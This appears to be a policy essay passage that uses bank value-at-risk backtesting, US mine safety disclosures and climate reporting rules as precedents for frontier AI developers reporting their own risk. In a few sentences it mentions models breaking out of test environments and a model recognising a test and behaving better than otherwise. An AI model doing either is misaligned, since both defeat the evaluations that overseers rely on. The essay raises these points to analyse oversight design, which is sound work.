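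The threat of a lawsuit gives investors some protection that the state laws lack. If a $1 trillion company lost 1% of its value, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, and although only some of them could claim, a settlement could be far larger than California's $1 million penalty. But the threat also gives developers a reason to publish the least informative reports, because a structured argument contains hundreds of statements that could turn out to be false and a one-word grade contains almost none. SB 53 and its successors require developers to publish something, but leave them plenty of room to be vague.

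## Banks' reports of their own trading risk

Large banks have long published numerical estimates of their own risk, which no frontier developer appears to do. Regulators use these estimates, which the banks calculate themselves, to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. Regulators can also check the estimates against later losses. Even so, studies have found that banks understated their risk, mainly when they had the most to gain.

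### Value at risk and the backtest

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trades over a set period, at a set level of confidence. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level expects to lose less than that on 99 trading days out of 100. The figure does not measure how much the bank could lose on the remaining day, which could be $51 million or $5 billion.

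Banks usually base the estimate on one to three years of past prices and have a lot of freedom in choosing the assumptions. Under rules from 1996, a bank scales its one-day figure up to ten days and holds at least three times the result as capital. The bank in the example would need about $474 million. If it cut its estimate by a fifth, to $40 million, it would need $379 million.

To discourage this, supervisors compare the figure with the bank's actual results over the last 250 trading days, a test known as backtesting. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the figure. *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), by the Basle Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sorts the results into three zones. Banks with up to four breaches are in the green zone and face no penalty. In the yellow zone, from five to nine breaches,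 the multiplier of three generally rises by between 0.40 and 0.85. In the red zone, at ten or more, it rises to four, and supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

The table shows how well the test detects bad models. The second column assumes that daily results follow a bell curve.

| Share of days the model really covers | How far it understates value at risk | Expected breaches in 250 days | Chance of a green result |
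|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 44% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

A bank that understates its risk by 12% passes almost half the time, and an accurate bank fails about one year in nine. The Committee created the yellow zone because it accepted that no single cutoff would catch the inaccurate models without also catching many accurate ones.

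The penalty is also mild. If the bank in the example understates its risk by a fifth and has eight breaches, its multiplier rises to 3.75. It then holds 3.75 times a figure that is 20% too low, which is what an honest bank would have held all along. The Committee intended roughly this result, since it set the increases to bring a model back up to the 99% standard. A bank that is caught has therefore had the use of the money until then, although it also faces closer supervision and could lose permission to use its model.

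### What banks did when capital was short

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the value-at-risk figures and breach counts of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher figure, but it should still have a breach on only one day in a hundred. Extra breaches therefore suggest that the bank reported too low a figure, however risky its trades were.

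Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%.

An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Their models were too cautious in calm markets and far too optimistic in the crisis, when supervisors most needed accurate figures. Someone who looked only at the average for the whole period, which was close to 0.63, would have missed both errors.

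A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis might have lost capital and had its model fail at the same time, without deliberately understating its risk. Begley and colleagues tested this by looking at banks that already had so many breaches that they could expect to end up in the yellow zone, and so had less to lose from understating their risk. These banks averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could still expect to stay in the green zone. A model's quality is unlikely to change abruptly at the boundary between the two groups. But only 24 of the quarterly observations were in the yellow group, and a bank with many recent breaches may just have a bad model.

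The main result also depends heavily on the crisis years. Without them, the link between low capital and breaches was statistically indistinguishable from zero once the researchers controlled for differences between banks and between quarters. The study is good evidence that banks understate risk under severe pressure, but weak evidence about what they do in normal times.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

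Loans allow a cleaner comparison because two banks can estimate the risk of the same borrower. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied German banks after a 2007 reform let them use their own estimates of the chance that a borrower would default within a year. Banks had to hold less capital against a loan when their estimate was lower.

Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore estimated the chance of default both for loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and for loans with a standard requirement. Many companies also borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system.

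Behn and colleagues studied 45 banks that adopted the new system, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. For the same company in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical loan, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
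|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

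They do not accuse the banks of fraud. The understatement was mostly in loans made after the reform. The banks did not suddenly cut their estimates for existing loans, which a supervisor might have noticed. Part of the explanation may be a "winner's curse", in which the bank with the most optimistic estimate for a company offers it the best terms and wins its business. The estimates that reach the regulator would then be too low on average, even if every bank were honest.

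AI developers could face a similar problem. If several of them have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger is probably the first to release. A regulator that received risk estimates only for released models would see a sample biased towards underestimates.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012 a London trading portfolio at JPMorgan Chase pushed the bank over its own value-at-risk limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the bank, still over the limit, rushed to adopt a new value-at-risk model for the unit that ran the portfolio. The portfolio's reported value at risk immediately fell by half, which ended the breach and left room for further risky trades. The model relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and the bank withdrew it in May. The portfolio lost at least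 $6.2 billion that year.

The bank told its main regulator about the new model in routine notices, and the regulator did not ask why the measured risk had halved overnight. The subcommittee also criticised the bank for not telling investors about the change. A change of method can matter more than a change in the figure, and this would also apply to an AI developer that rewrote its risk thresholds. In February, another of the bank's risk measures had shown a possible yearly loss of $6.3 billion, but staff in the unit dismissed it as "garbage".

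### How regulators responded

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed a package that limits banks' discretion. It sets minimum values for estimated default risk, specifies more closely how banks must make their estimates, and includes an "output floor". The floor prevents a bank's models from reducing its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. This limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, even if nobody can prove that the model is wrong. By 2021, major jurisdictions had not implemented the package, and bank lobby groups were resisting it.

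The European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models in 2017, with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that closer supervision, or even having supervisors write the models, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever the rules measured. They think simpler rules might work better.

The Committee's newer rules base capital for trading risk on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which captures some of what value at risk leaves out. The version published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) keeps the backtest and its three zones, and ten breaches still raise a bank's multiplier by a third, now from 1.5 to 2.

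### Why a catastrophe can't be backtested

A bank with an accurate model has a 1% chance of a breach on any trading day, and an AI developer might have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The bank's supervisor sees 250 results a year, but the developer's regulator would see only one. Running the Basel backtest on the developer would therefore take 250 years, and if the 1% estimate were right, two or three catastrophes would be expected in that time.

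Suppose a developer says its yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% and a critic says it is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, if the developer is right, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the critic is right. Someone who initially thought the two claims equally likely should give the developer's claim a probability of about 52% after ten years without a catastrophe. To reach 95%, they would need about 330 such years.

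Combining the records of several companies adds only limited evidence. If nine developers each went ten years without a catastrophe, the probability would rise to about 69%, assuming they all posed the same constant risk. But developers replace their models several times a year, so a clean record mostly describes models that are no longer in use. A single catastrophe would favour the critic's claim by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use to the regulator.

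Banks are therefore probably a best case for self-reported risk. They understated their risk even though supervisors could compare their estimates with results every quarter and charge them for the difference. If a regulator made developers delay any model with an estimated risk above 1%, a developer would have a similar reason to estimate 0.9%, and nobody could check that estimate against results.

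### What could stand in for a backtest

Near misses are one substitute, because they happen often enough to count. For example, a developer could forecast that its models will break out of a test environment no more than twice a year, and publish the result. If the true average were two, the chance of eight or more in a year would be about one in 900, so a single year with eight would show that the forecast was almost certainly wrong. But the developer would still have to estimate how many near misses turn into catastrophes. At two near misses a year, the yearly risk is 1% if one in 200 becomes a catastrophe and 0.1% if one in 2,000 does. The developer and the critic would still disagree as widely, but about a fraction that nobody has observed. A developer could also meet its forecast by searching less thoroughly for near misses.

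Outside tests can check particular claims in a safety argument. If a developer says its filters block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, a tester can make 250 attempts and count the failures, as a bank supervisor does. The same error rates would apply, so filters that actually block only 98% would get a green result 44% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but 250 variations on one trick are closer to a single attempt. A real attacker might also use a trick the tester never thought of. When the threat comes from the model itself, the model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

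A regulator could also ask several developers to estimate the same thing, such as the chance that a small group with basic training could make a known weapon with the help of one particular public model. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made this kind of comparison using loans that several banks had made jointly, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The regulator could ask a developer whose estimate was a tenth of everyone else's to explain it, though that estimate might be the right one. If all the developers were too optimistic, the comparison would not reveal it. In the German study, comparing banks showed which estimates were lower, but only actual defaults showed that they were too low.

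Another check, based on the German interest rates, is to look for a second number that a company has a reason to get right. For an AI developer, that might be the price of insurance against harm its models cause, because an insurer loses money if it sets the price too low. But insurers limit how much they will pay, so a premium for the first $1 billion of damage is weak evidence about the chance of a $50 trillion disaster.

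## Mine safety records in US annual reports

Unlike banks, which calculate the risk figures they report, US mine owners take most of their safety figures from government inspectors' records. Since 2010, section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, mainly a financial reform law, has required listed mine owners to include those records in their quarterly and annual reports. This requirement is the closest precedent for putting safety data in a financial report. Mines appear to have become somewhat safer once their owners had to report the records to investors, even though the records were already on a government website.

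### Why Congress put mine safety in a finance law

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company. Congress was working on Dodd-Frank at the time, and Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia introduced an amendment to make listed mining companies disclose their safety records.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Specialized Corporate Disclosure* (Lynn, 2011) argues that Congress acted for reasons of public policy, not because it thought companies had misled their shareholders. Lynn, a former chief counsel of the SEC division that oversees company filings, sees a "shame" factor, since the reports make it easier to spot the companies with the most violations. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, said the law would make it difficult for companies like Massey to hide their safety records from shareholders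 and the public (ISHN, *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records*, 2011). The word "hide" overstated the problem, because anyone could look up a mine's record online, though few investors would have thought to do so.

### What mine owners report

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor, must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), the rule that implements section 1503, requires separate figures for each US mine, including:

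- violations that could contribute significantly to a safety or health hazard
- orders for failing to fix a violation in time
- "unwarrantable" failures to follow safety standards, and "flagrant" violations
- imminent danger orders, which require the operator to withdraw miners from a dangerous area
- the total value of the fines MSHA has proposed
- deaths.

A US company must also file a current report (Form 8-K) within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, or a notice that one of its mines has a pattern of serious violations or may be developing one. The SEC considered the deadline fair because these events are clear, so managers don't have to decide quickly whether one is material. Companies filed 116 such reports in roughly the first 15 months. They were still filing them in the summer of 2026, according to SECFilingData's *8-K Item 1.04 Filings*.

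Some commenters wanted the SEC to apply a lighter standard of liability, arguing that the information was not meant to inform investment decisions. The SEC refused, so the executives who certify the rest of the report also certify the safety record.

Lynn's main objection is that many of the reported events are immaterial. In November 2010, for example, Massey reported an order and added that nobody had been hurt. Lynn warns that such reports create "noise", so shareholders have to read through many filings to find the few that matter. That is a real drawback, but the lack of a materiality test also makes section 1503 interesting for AI, because a company must report a miner's death whether or not it affects the share price. Congress can evidently require companies to report harm to other people without showing that the harm would affect investors.

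The rule also proved easy to follow. In 2014, the law firm Crowell found that companies understood it and that the SEC had little to criticise.

### What changed at the mines

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners file reports with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. Both groups had the same inspectors and safety laws, and the government published the records of both. Only the first group had to repeat those records in financial reports, so a change in that group relative to the second is evidence of the effect of repeating them. If injuries had fallen by 18% in the first group and 5% in the second, for instance, the method would attribute a fall of about 13% to the reporting requirement.

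Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a study that covered 151 listed mine owners. At their mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to other mines. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, fell by 0.9%.

In a mine with 500 workers and eight injuries a year, those percentages would mean about one fewer injury a year and a loss of output equal to the work of four or five people. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the injury would have been. Christensen and colleagues say the law's merit depends on this trade-off, but they don't claim that the law was worthwhile.

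### Why repeating public data might matter

The study's explanation is that financial reports made investors more aware of safety problems, which gave managers a reason to prevent them. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* quotes the study's description of SEC filings as "effectively the billboards of the financial community". Investors may not know about MSHA's website or may find its data hard to interpret.

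Christensen and colleagues tested this with share prices. The median fall in a company's share price was 1.4 percentage points larger when a safety citation appeared in a current report as well as on MSHA's website than when it appeared only on the website. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a current report of an imminent danger order reduced a company's value by 0.39% on average. For a company worth $2 billion, 0.39% is $7.8 million and 1.4% is $28 million. Even the smaller sum is about 35 times the $220,000 maximum fine Congress set in 2006 for a flagrant violation.

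Mutual funds also sold shares in companies that received imminent danger orders. Their holdings fell more than twice as much if the company had filed a current report on the order, and funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly.

The timing of the cases weakens this evidence. US-listed owners have had to file these reports since August 2010, so the cases that appeared only on the website presumably date mostly from before then. Investors may have become more nervous about mine safety after Upper Big Branch, whatever the form of disclosure. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* also found that the market did not react to the safety figures in coal companies' periodic reports, and found only mixed evidence that it reacted to deaths. Both results can be right, because a current report is news, whereas a quarterly total repeats events that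 may be months old.

Managers may also have reacted without pressure from investors. A chief executive who has to certify a table of violations is likely to read it, and may then ask why one mine accounts for half of them.

### Safer mines or better-looking records

A fall in reported violations could mean that the mines were safer, that companies were hiding more, or that inspectors were finding less.

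MSHA's inspectors write the citations, so companies would find it hard to hide them. Injuries are easier to hide because mine operators report them to MSHA themselves. But the only injuries section 1503 covers are fatal ones, so concealing a broken arm would not improve a company's annual report. That makes the 13% fall in injuries more convincing than a fall in one of the figures the law made companies publish.

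Measuring citations per hour of inspection accounts for inspectors spending less time at listed companies' mines. The rate could still have fallen because inspectors became more lenient there, or because managers who now had to publish each citation argued harder against it. The fall in injuries counts against both explanations, since neither would prevent accidents. The fall in productivity also suggests that companies changed how they worked, because making a record look better should not slow down a mine.

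The Upper Big Branch disaster is a harder problem for measuring the effect of disclosure, because section 1503 took effect only four months later. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining*, found that after a mining disaster, less severe accidents fell by 23% and deaths by 68% at mines in the same state. They also found that the government inspects more and imposes more penalties after deaths. A revised version, *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, estimated that productivity fell by 11% in the second year after a disaster, at a cost about two and a half times the value of the safety gains. These effects are much larger than those Christensen and colleagues attribute to disclosure.

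Comparing the two groups of mines removes the effect of the disaster if it changed both groups equally. But listed companies may have reacted more, because one of them owned the mine that exploded and their shareholders had just seen what a disaster could cost. The share-price and mutual-fund results support disclosure as the cause, since they concern particular filings, but the disaster may partly explain them too. Disclosure probably made mines safer, though perhaps by less than 13%.

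Woody objects that section 1503 leaves out mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Christensen, the study's lead author, warns in *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that listed companies may also stop running the most dangerous mines and leave them to private or foreign owners, who may be no more careful. If that happened, listed companies' records would improve without any miner being safer. Christensen thinks such rules have real effects, but doubts that the SEC should enforce them and suspects that taxes or penalties would often work better. An AI developer could avoid a similar rule by staying private.

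### Inspectors, counts and shared definitions

Three features of mining made the law's figures credible, and frontier AI has little of any of them.

**Government inspectors produce most of the data.** A mine owner who wanted fewer violations had to persuade an inspector or run a safer mine. No government inspector visits an AI developer four times a year, and state laws so far rely mainly on developers' own reports. The closest equivalent is an outside reviewer such as METR, which works only with the developer's agreement.

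Mine safety violations and injuries are frequent enough to count. Between October 2024 and the end of March 2025, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued 43,819 violations, of which it rated 8,240 significant and substantial. Mine operators reported 2,201 injuries, including 14 deaths, according to MSHA's *Informational Alert*. If injuries happen independently of one another, a company needs about 400 a year before a 13% fall can be distinguished from chance. Anthropic has reported four break-ins by its models, too few to detect a 13% fall.

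Even in mining, this works only for common harms. At 14 deaths in six months, detecting a 13% fall in industry-wide deaths would take about 15 years of data before a new law and another 15 after it. The study therefore can't show whether section 1503 made another Upper Big Branch, the disaster that led to the law, less likely. Fewer violations and injuries probably mean a lower risk of explosions, but nobody has established a similar link for AI near misses. Some proposals for AI incident reporting would at least make developers count them.

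US mine safety records use shared definitions. An imminent danger order means the same thing at every US mine because all such orders are issued under the same section of a 1977 law. The SEC left foreign mines out of its rule partly because other countries define violations differently, which would have made the figures impossible to compare. AI developers' figures would have the same problem, because each developer sets its own capability thresholds and can rewrite them. State laws may gradually supply common definitions, at least for serious incidents.

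Researchers could also compare listed mines with thousands of unlisted ones. If Congress passed a similar rule for the few companies that train frontier models, researchers would have almost no comparison group and might never find out whether the rule worked.

### Moving public AI safety information into annual reports

Much information about AI safety is already public, as mine safety records were, but it is scattered across developers' model reports, Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews. A shareholder who reads only the annual report might see none of it.

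A rule modelled on section 1503 could require developers to include a short table in their annual reports listing each frontier model released that year, its published risk grade, any fines or official findings, and the conclusions of outside reviewers. Compiling it would cost almost nothing. Judging by the mine safety disclosures, some investors would notice information they had previously missed, and the executives who certified the table would have to read it.

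Developers might change what they publish if it had to appear in their annual reports. An MSHA inspector does not write a milder citation because it will appear in an annual report, but a developer's lawyers might well prefer a milder risk grade if the chief executive had to certify it. A table limited to fines, official findings and outside reviews would mostly avoid this problem, although it would be nearly empty at present and a developer could still invite fewer reviewers.

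## Climate reporting rules and their effects

Mine owners publish figures that government inspectors recorded, whereas companies that report greenhouse gas emissions calculate their own, using a method that an environmental nonprofit and a business association first published in 2001. Two studies found that emissions fell by about 8% after governments made companies or plants report them. But regulators and courts have cut back several of the reporting mandates since 2025, and an AI safety rule would meet the same objections.

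### From a voluntary framework to law

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The regulators worried that investors could not tell which companies stood to lose money from floods, heat or a shift away from fossil fuels. In 2017 the Task Force recommended 11 disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One was scenario analysis, in which a company describes how its business would cope if, for example, governments limited warming to 2°C.

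Thousands of organisations endorsed the recommendations, but endorsing them took little effort. In its last progress report, in 2023, the Task Force found that 58% of the companies it examined had disclosed at least five of the 11 items for 2022, and only 4% had disclosed all 11.

In June 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned the recommendations into formal standards. The ISSB is a sister body of the board that writes accounting standards for most countries outside the United States. It can't make anyone use its standards, but more than 30 countries and territories have adopted them or are working on it.

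The European Union went further with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022. The directive was meant to make about 50,000 companies report on climate, pollution, workers and other subjects, under the double materiality test and with outside assurance. The first reports came out in 2025. By then the European Commission had proposed cutting back the requirements to save companies money, and in December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. They also dropped a plan to require stronger assurance later. Most of the companies still covered will first report in 2028. Non-European companies with large EU sales follow a year later, and these could include the biggest US AI developers.

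The SEC proposed a climate rule in March 2022 and adopted a weaker one on 6 March 2024, by three votes to two. Opponents sued at once, and within a month the SEC had suspended the rule until the courts decided. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC voted to stop defending it. An appeals court then declined to settle the matter for the agency and told it to either defend the rule or reconsider it. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), published in June, proposes to withdraw the entire rule. The withdrawal was apparently not final by late 2026, but no company has ever had to comply with the rule.

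In October 2023 California passed two laws that cover both private and listed companies. SB 253 requires companies to report their emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report every two years on climate-related financial risk. According to the law firm O'Melveny, companies could base their SB 261 reports on the TCFD's recommendations or the ISSB's standards, so following a voluntary framework became one way to comply with the law. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let part of SB 253 stand but found the rest of it and all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional.

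| Rule | Who it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISSB standards | Companies in places that adopt them | Adopted or under way in more than 30 countries and territories |
| EU directive | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | In force, much narrowed; most companies first report in 2028 |
| SEC climate rule | Nearly all companies that report to the SEC | Never took effect; withdrawal proposed |
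| California SB 253 | About 1,971 companies with revenue over $1 billion | First reports due 10 November 2026; supply-chain part likely unconstitutional |
| California SB 261 | About 2,675 companies with revenue over $500 million | Blocked since November 2025 |

The estimates for California come from the court's opinion, as reported in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The state delayed even the surviving part of SB 253, moving the first deadline from June to August (Dechert, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation*, 2025). The deadline later moved to November.

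### One unit and three kinds of emissions

Nearly all of these rules draw on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, published in 2001. It converts every gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 tonnes of methane reports 1,280 tonnes. The 100-year period is a convention. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane would count as about 84 tonnes, and the same plant would report 1,840 tonnes. Companies can still add and compare their figures because they all use the same period.

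The protocol sorts emissions into three "scopes", which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines as follows:

- Scope 1 is direct emissions, from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries.
- Scope 2 is emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else up and down the supply chain, including the emissions of suppliers and of customers who use the product.

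Direct emissions are the most reliable figure, because a company knows how much fuel it burned. They can also be added across companies without double counting, because only one company reports each tonne.

The rules for purchased energy are slightly looser. A company that uses a billion kilowatt-hours from a grid emitting 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour is responsible for 400,000 tonnes. If it buys renewable energy certificates for all that power, the protocol lets it report zero under a second method, as long as it reports both numbers.

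Data on supply-chain emissions are much weaker. Suppose a carmaker buys 1,000 tonnes of steel for $800,000. It seldom knows what the steel mill emitted, so it may multiply the price by an industry average, say 2.5 kg per dollar, and report 2,000 tonnes of emissions. If it switches to cleaner steel costing $1 million, the same formula gives 2,500 tonnes, so its reported emissions rise even though its actual emissions fall. The figures also overlap, because the mill's direct emissions appear again in the supply-chain totals of the carmaker, the parts supplier and the dealer.

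Like direct emissions, safety spending can be reported from a developer's own records in an existing unit, dollars, but it has no agreed boundary like the protocol's. Residual risk has neither an agreed boundary nor a unit. A regulator could choose a unit, such as expected deaths per year, but converting test results to deaths would rest on far less science than converting methane to its carbon dioxide equivalent. Much of the risk also depends on what customers do with a model, so it resembles supply-chain emissions more than safety spending does.

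The SEC's 2024 rule contained a precedent for reporting spending by purpose. It would have required a company to state, in the notes to its audited accounts, its costs from hurricanes, floods and other severe weather if they reached both 1% of its pre-tax profit or loss and $100,000. The company would have reported the full amount of any cost to which the weather was a "significant contributing factor". Auditors could probably work with that test, but for AI it would let a developer count the whole cost of any training run in which safety played a significant part. The same broad definition made a falling safety budget look like a rising one in the invented example above.

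### Whether emissions fell

Britain has required its listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. Downar and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, measured the effect using the verified emissions figures that large industrial sites in Europe must submit to the EU's carbon market, which publishes them. They compared the sites of affected British companies with those of other European companies before and after 2013. Emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross margins did not change significantly, which suggests that the cuts were not prohibitively expensive.

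As with the mines, the site-level figures were public before the law passed. The new rule gave shareholders a total for each company. But Britain also introduced an extra carbon tax on power stations in April 2013, which is the obvious other explanation for any fall in British companies' emissions, at least in the power sector.

The best American evidence comes from a different kind of mandate, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that required plants emitting more than 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to measure and report their emissions from 2010. The EPA first published the figures in January 2012, and this gap helps to separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that manufacturing plants cut their emissions by 7.9% after publication. Tomar attributes the fall mainly to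 benchmarking, as managers could compare their plants with similar ones for the first time, and to companies' worries about future regulation. Only two years of figures predate publication, so it is hard to be sure that emissions weren't already falling.

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that power plants under the same programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7%. They also found that companies owning both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some of their emissions to the plants that didn't have to report. Part of the reported improvement was therefore not a real reduction, and the published data alone would not have revealed this. An AI developer could similarly move risky work to a partner or subsidiary outside the rule.

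Benchmarking might work well among frontier developers, who watch each other closely and would presumably read one another's safety figures as soon as they were published. But the figures would have to measure the same thing, and comparing them could lead developers to spend either more or less on safety. A plant manager who learns that rivals burn less fuel can save money and reduce emissions by matching them, whereas a developer that learns it spends 8% of its research budget on safety while its rivals spend 3% could save money by cutting its safety spending.

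### What it cost and what investors did

The SEC estimated that its rule would cost each company between about $197,000 and $739,000 a year on average over the first ten years. It now estimates that withdrawing the rule would save companies $4.9 billion a year in total, a large sum because the rule covered almost all companies that report to the SEC. If safety reporting cost ten times the SEC's upper figure, the nine AI developers that the Future of Life Institute grades would together pay about $67 million a year. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a safety rule for frontier developers, except perhaps for the smallest.

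Investors pay for climate information. In a 2022 survey by the ERM SustainAbility Institute, a consultancy's research arm, 39 US companies spent an average of $533,000 a year on climate disclosure, while 35 institutional investors spent an average of $1.37 million collecting and analysing climate data. The sample was small, and investors who answer such surveys probably care more about climate data than most. Managers of public pension funds also defended the SEC rule in August 2026, arguing that the information isn't always available otherwise (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

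It is less clear whether the information affects share prices. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, found that US companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, possibly because investors wanted compensation for holding riskier shares. Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, found that this pattern came from data vendors' estimates for companies that had not published their emissions, and that it disappeared when they used only company-reported figures. The vendors' estimates are based partly on company sales, so the original result may reflect growth more than carbon.

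I don't expect reporting rules to have much of their effect through share prices, because there is stronger evidence that reporting changes what managers do than what shareholders do.

### The objections to the SEC's authority

The SEC's main argument for withdrawing its climate rule is that it never had the power to adopt it. The 1933 law lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it sells shares, and the 1934 law has a shorter list for companies on an exchange. The SEC now says it can add only similar items, about a company's "business or financial characteristics". It cites its 1975 conclusion that it generally can't require disclosure "for the sole purpose of promoting social goals".

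In *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, an analysis for Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme, Dewey (2026) replies that the 1933 law lets the SEC require "such other information" as investors' protection calls for. Over the decades, Dewey notes, the SEC has added risk factors and management's discussion of results, neither of which has a direct equivalent in the law's original list. Dewey's other example, executive pay, is weaker because the original list already includes it. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute, which the SEC takes as a reason for caution, but Dewey notes that a court might be just as sceptical of the SEC's new, narrow reading.

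The SEC also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". Dewey warns that almost any disclosure about a systemic risk could qualify. Disclosure about catastrophic AI risk surely would. If the SEC adopts its narrow reading, a later commission that wanted a safety rule would first have to explain why the agency had been wrong. The mine safety rule avoided this problem because Congress ordered it, and Congress could order a rule for AI too.

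The SEC argues that the materiality test is "inherently rooted in financial considerations". Dewey replies that courts have also treated governance failures, legal violations and damage to reputation as material. The SEC also argues that limiting the rule to material emissions didn't save companies much, because a company has to choose a method, decide what to count and measure its emissions before it can know whether they are material. That is a good point, but it has less force for AI, because California and the EU already make the largest developers assess catastrophic risk.

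Critics also object that the SEC lacks scientific expertise and that Congress gave the job of collecting emissions data to the EPA. But in September 2025 the EPA proposed to stop collecting most of that data. The SEC also doesn't need expertise in everything it makes companies report, since it relies on a private board for most accounting standards. No such board exists for AI safety, so the objection is stronger there than it was for climate.

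The SEC also objects that a detailed rule on one subject would intrude on the states' power over how companies are run, because it would make every board and management team pay attention to that subject. Supporters of safety disclosure would say that getting that attention is the purpose. Dewey notes that the same administration defends state authority here while trying to override state laws on AI.

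Much of the opposition was political. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce supporting a "merit-neutral" framework, one that doesn't favour particular causes. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office wrote that the rules "were unlawful the day they were adopted" and noted that 24 states had objected to the original proposal. A safety rule might divide the parties less clearly, but a three-to-two vote is easily reversed when control of the commission changes, as happened with the climate rules.

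### Compelled speech

The remaining objection, based on the First Amendment, applies to Congress and the states as well as the SEC. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of another Dodd-Frank disclosure rule, which required companies to say that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that finance war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought the phrase forced companies to confess moral guilt.

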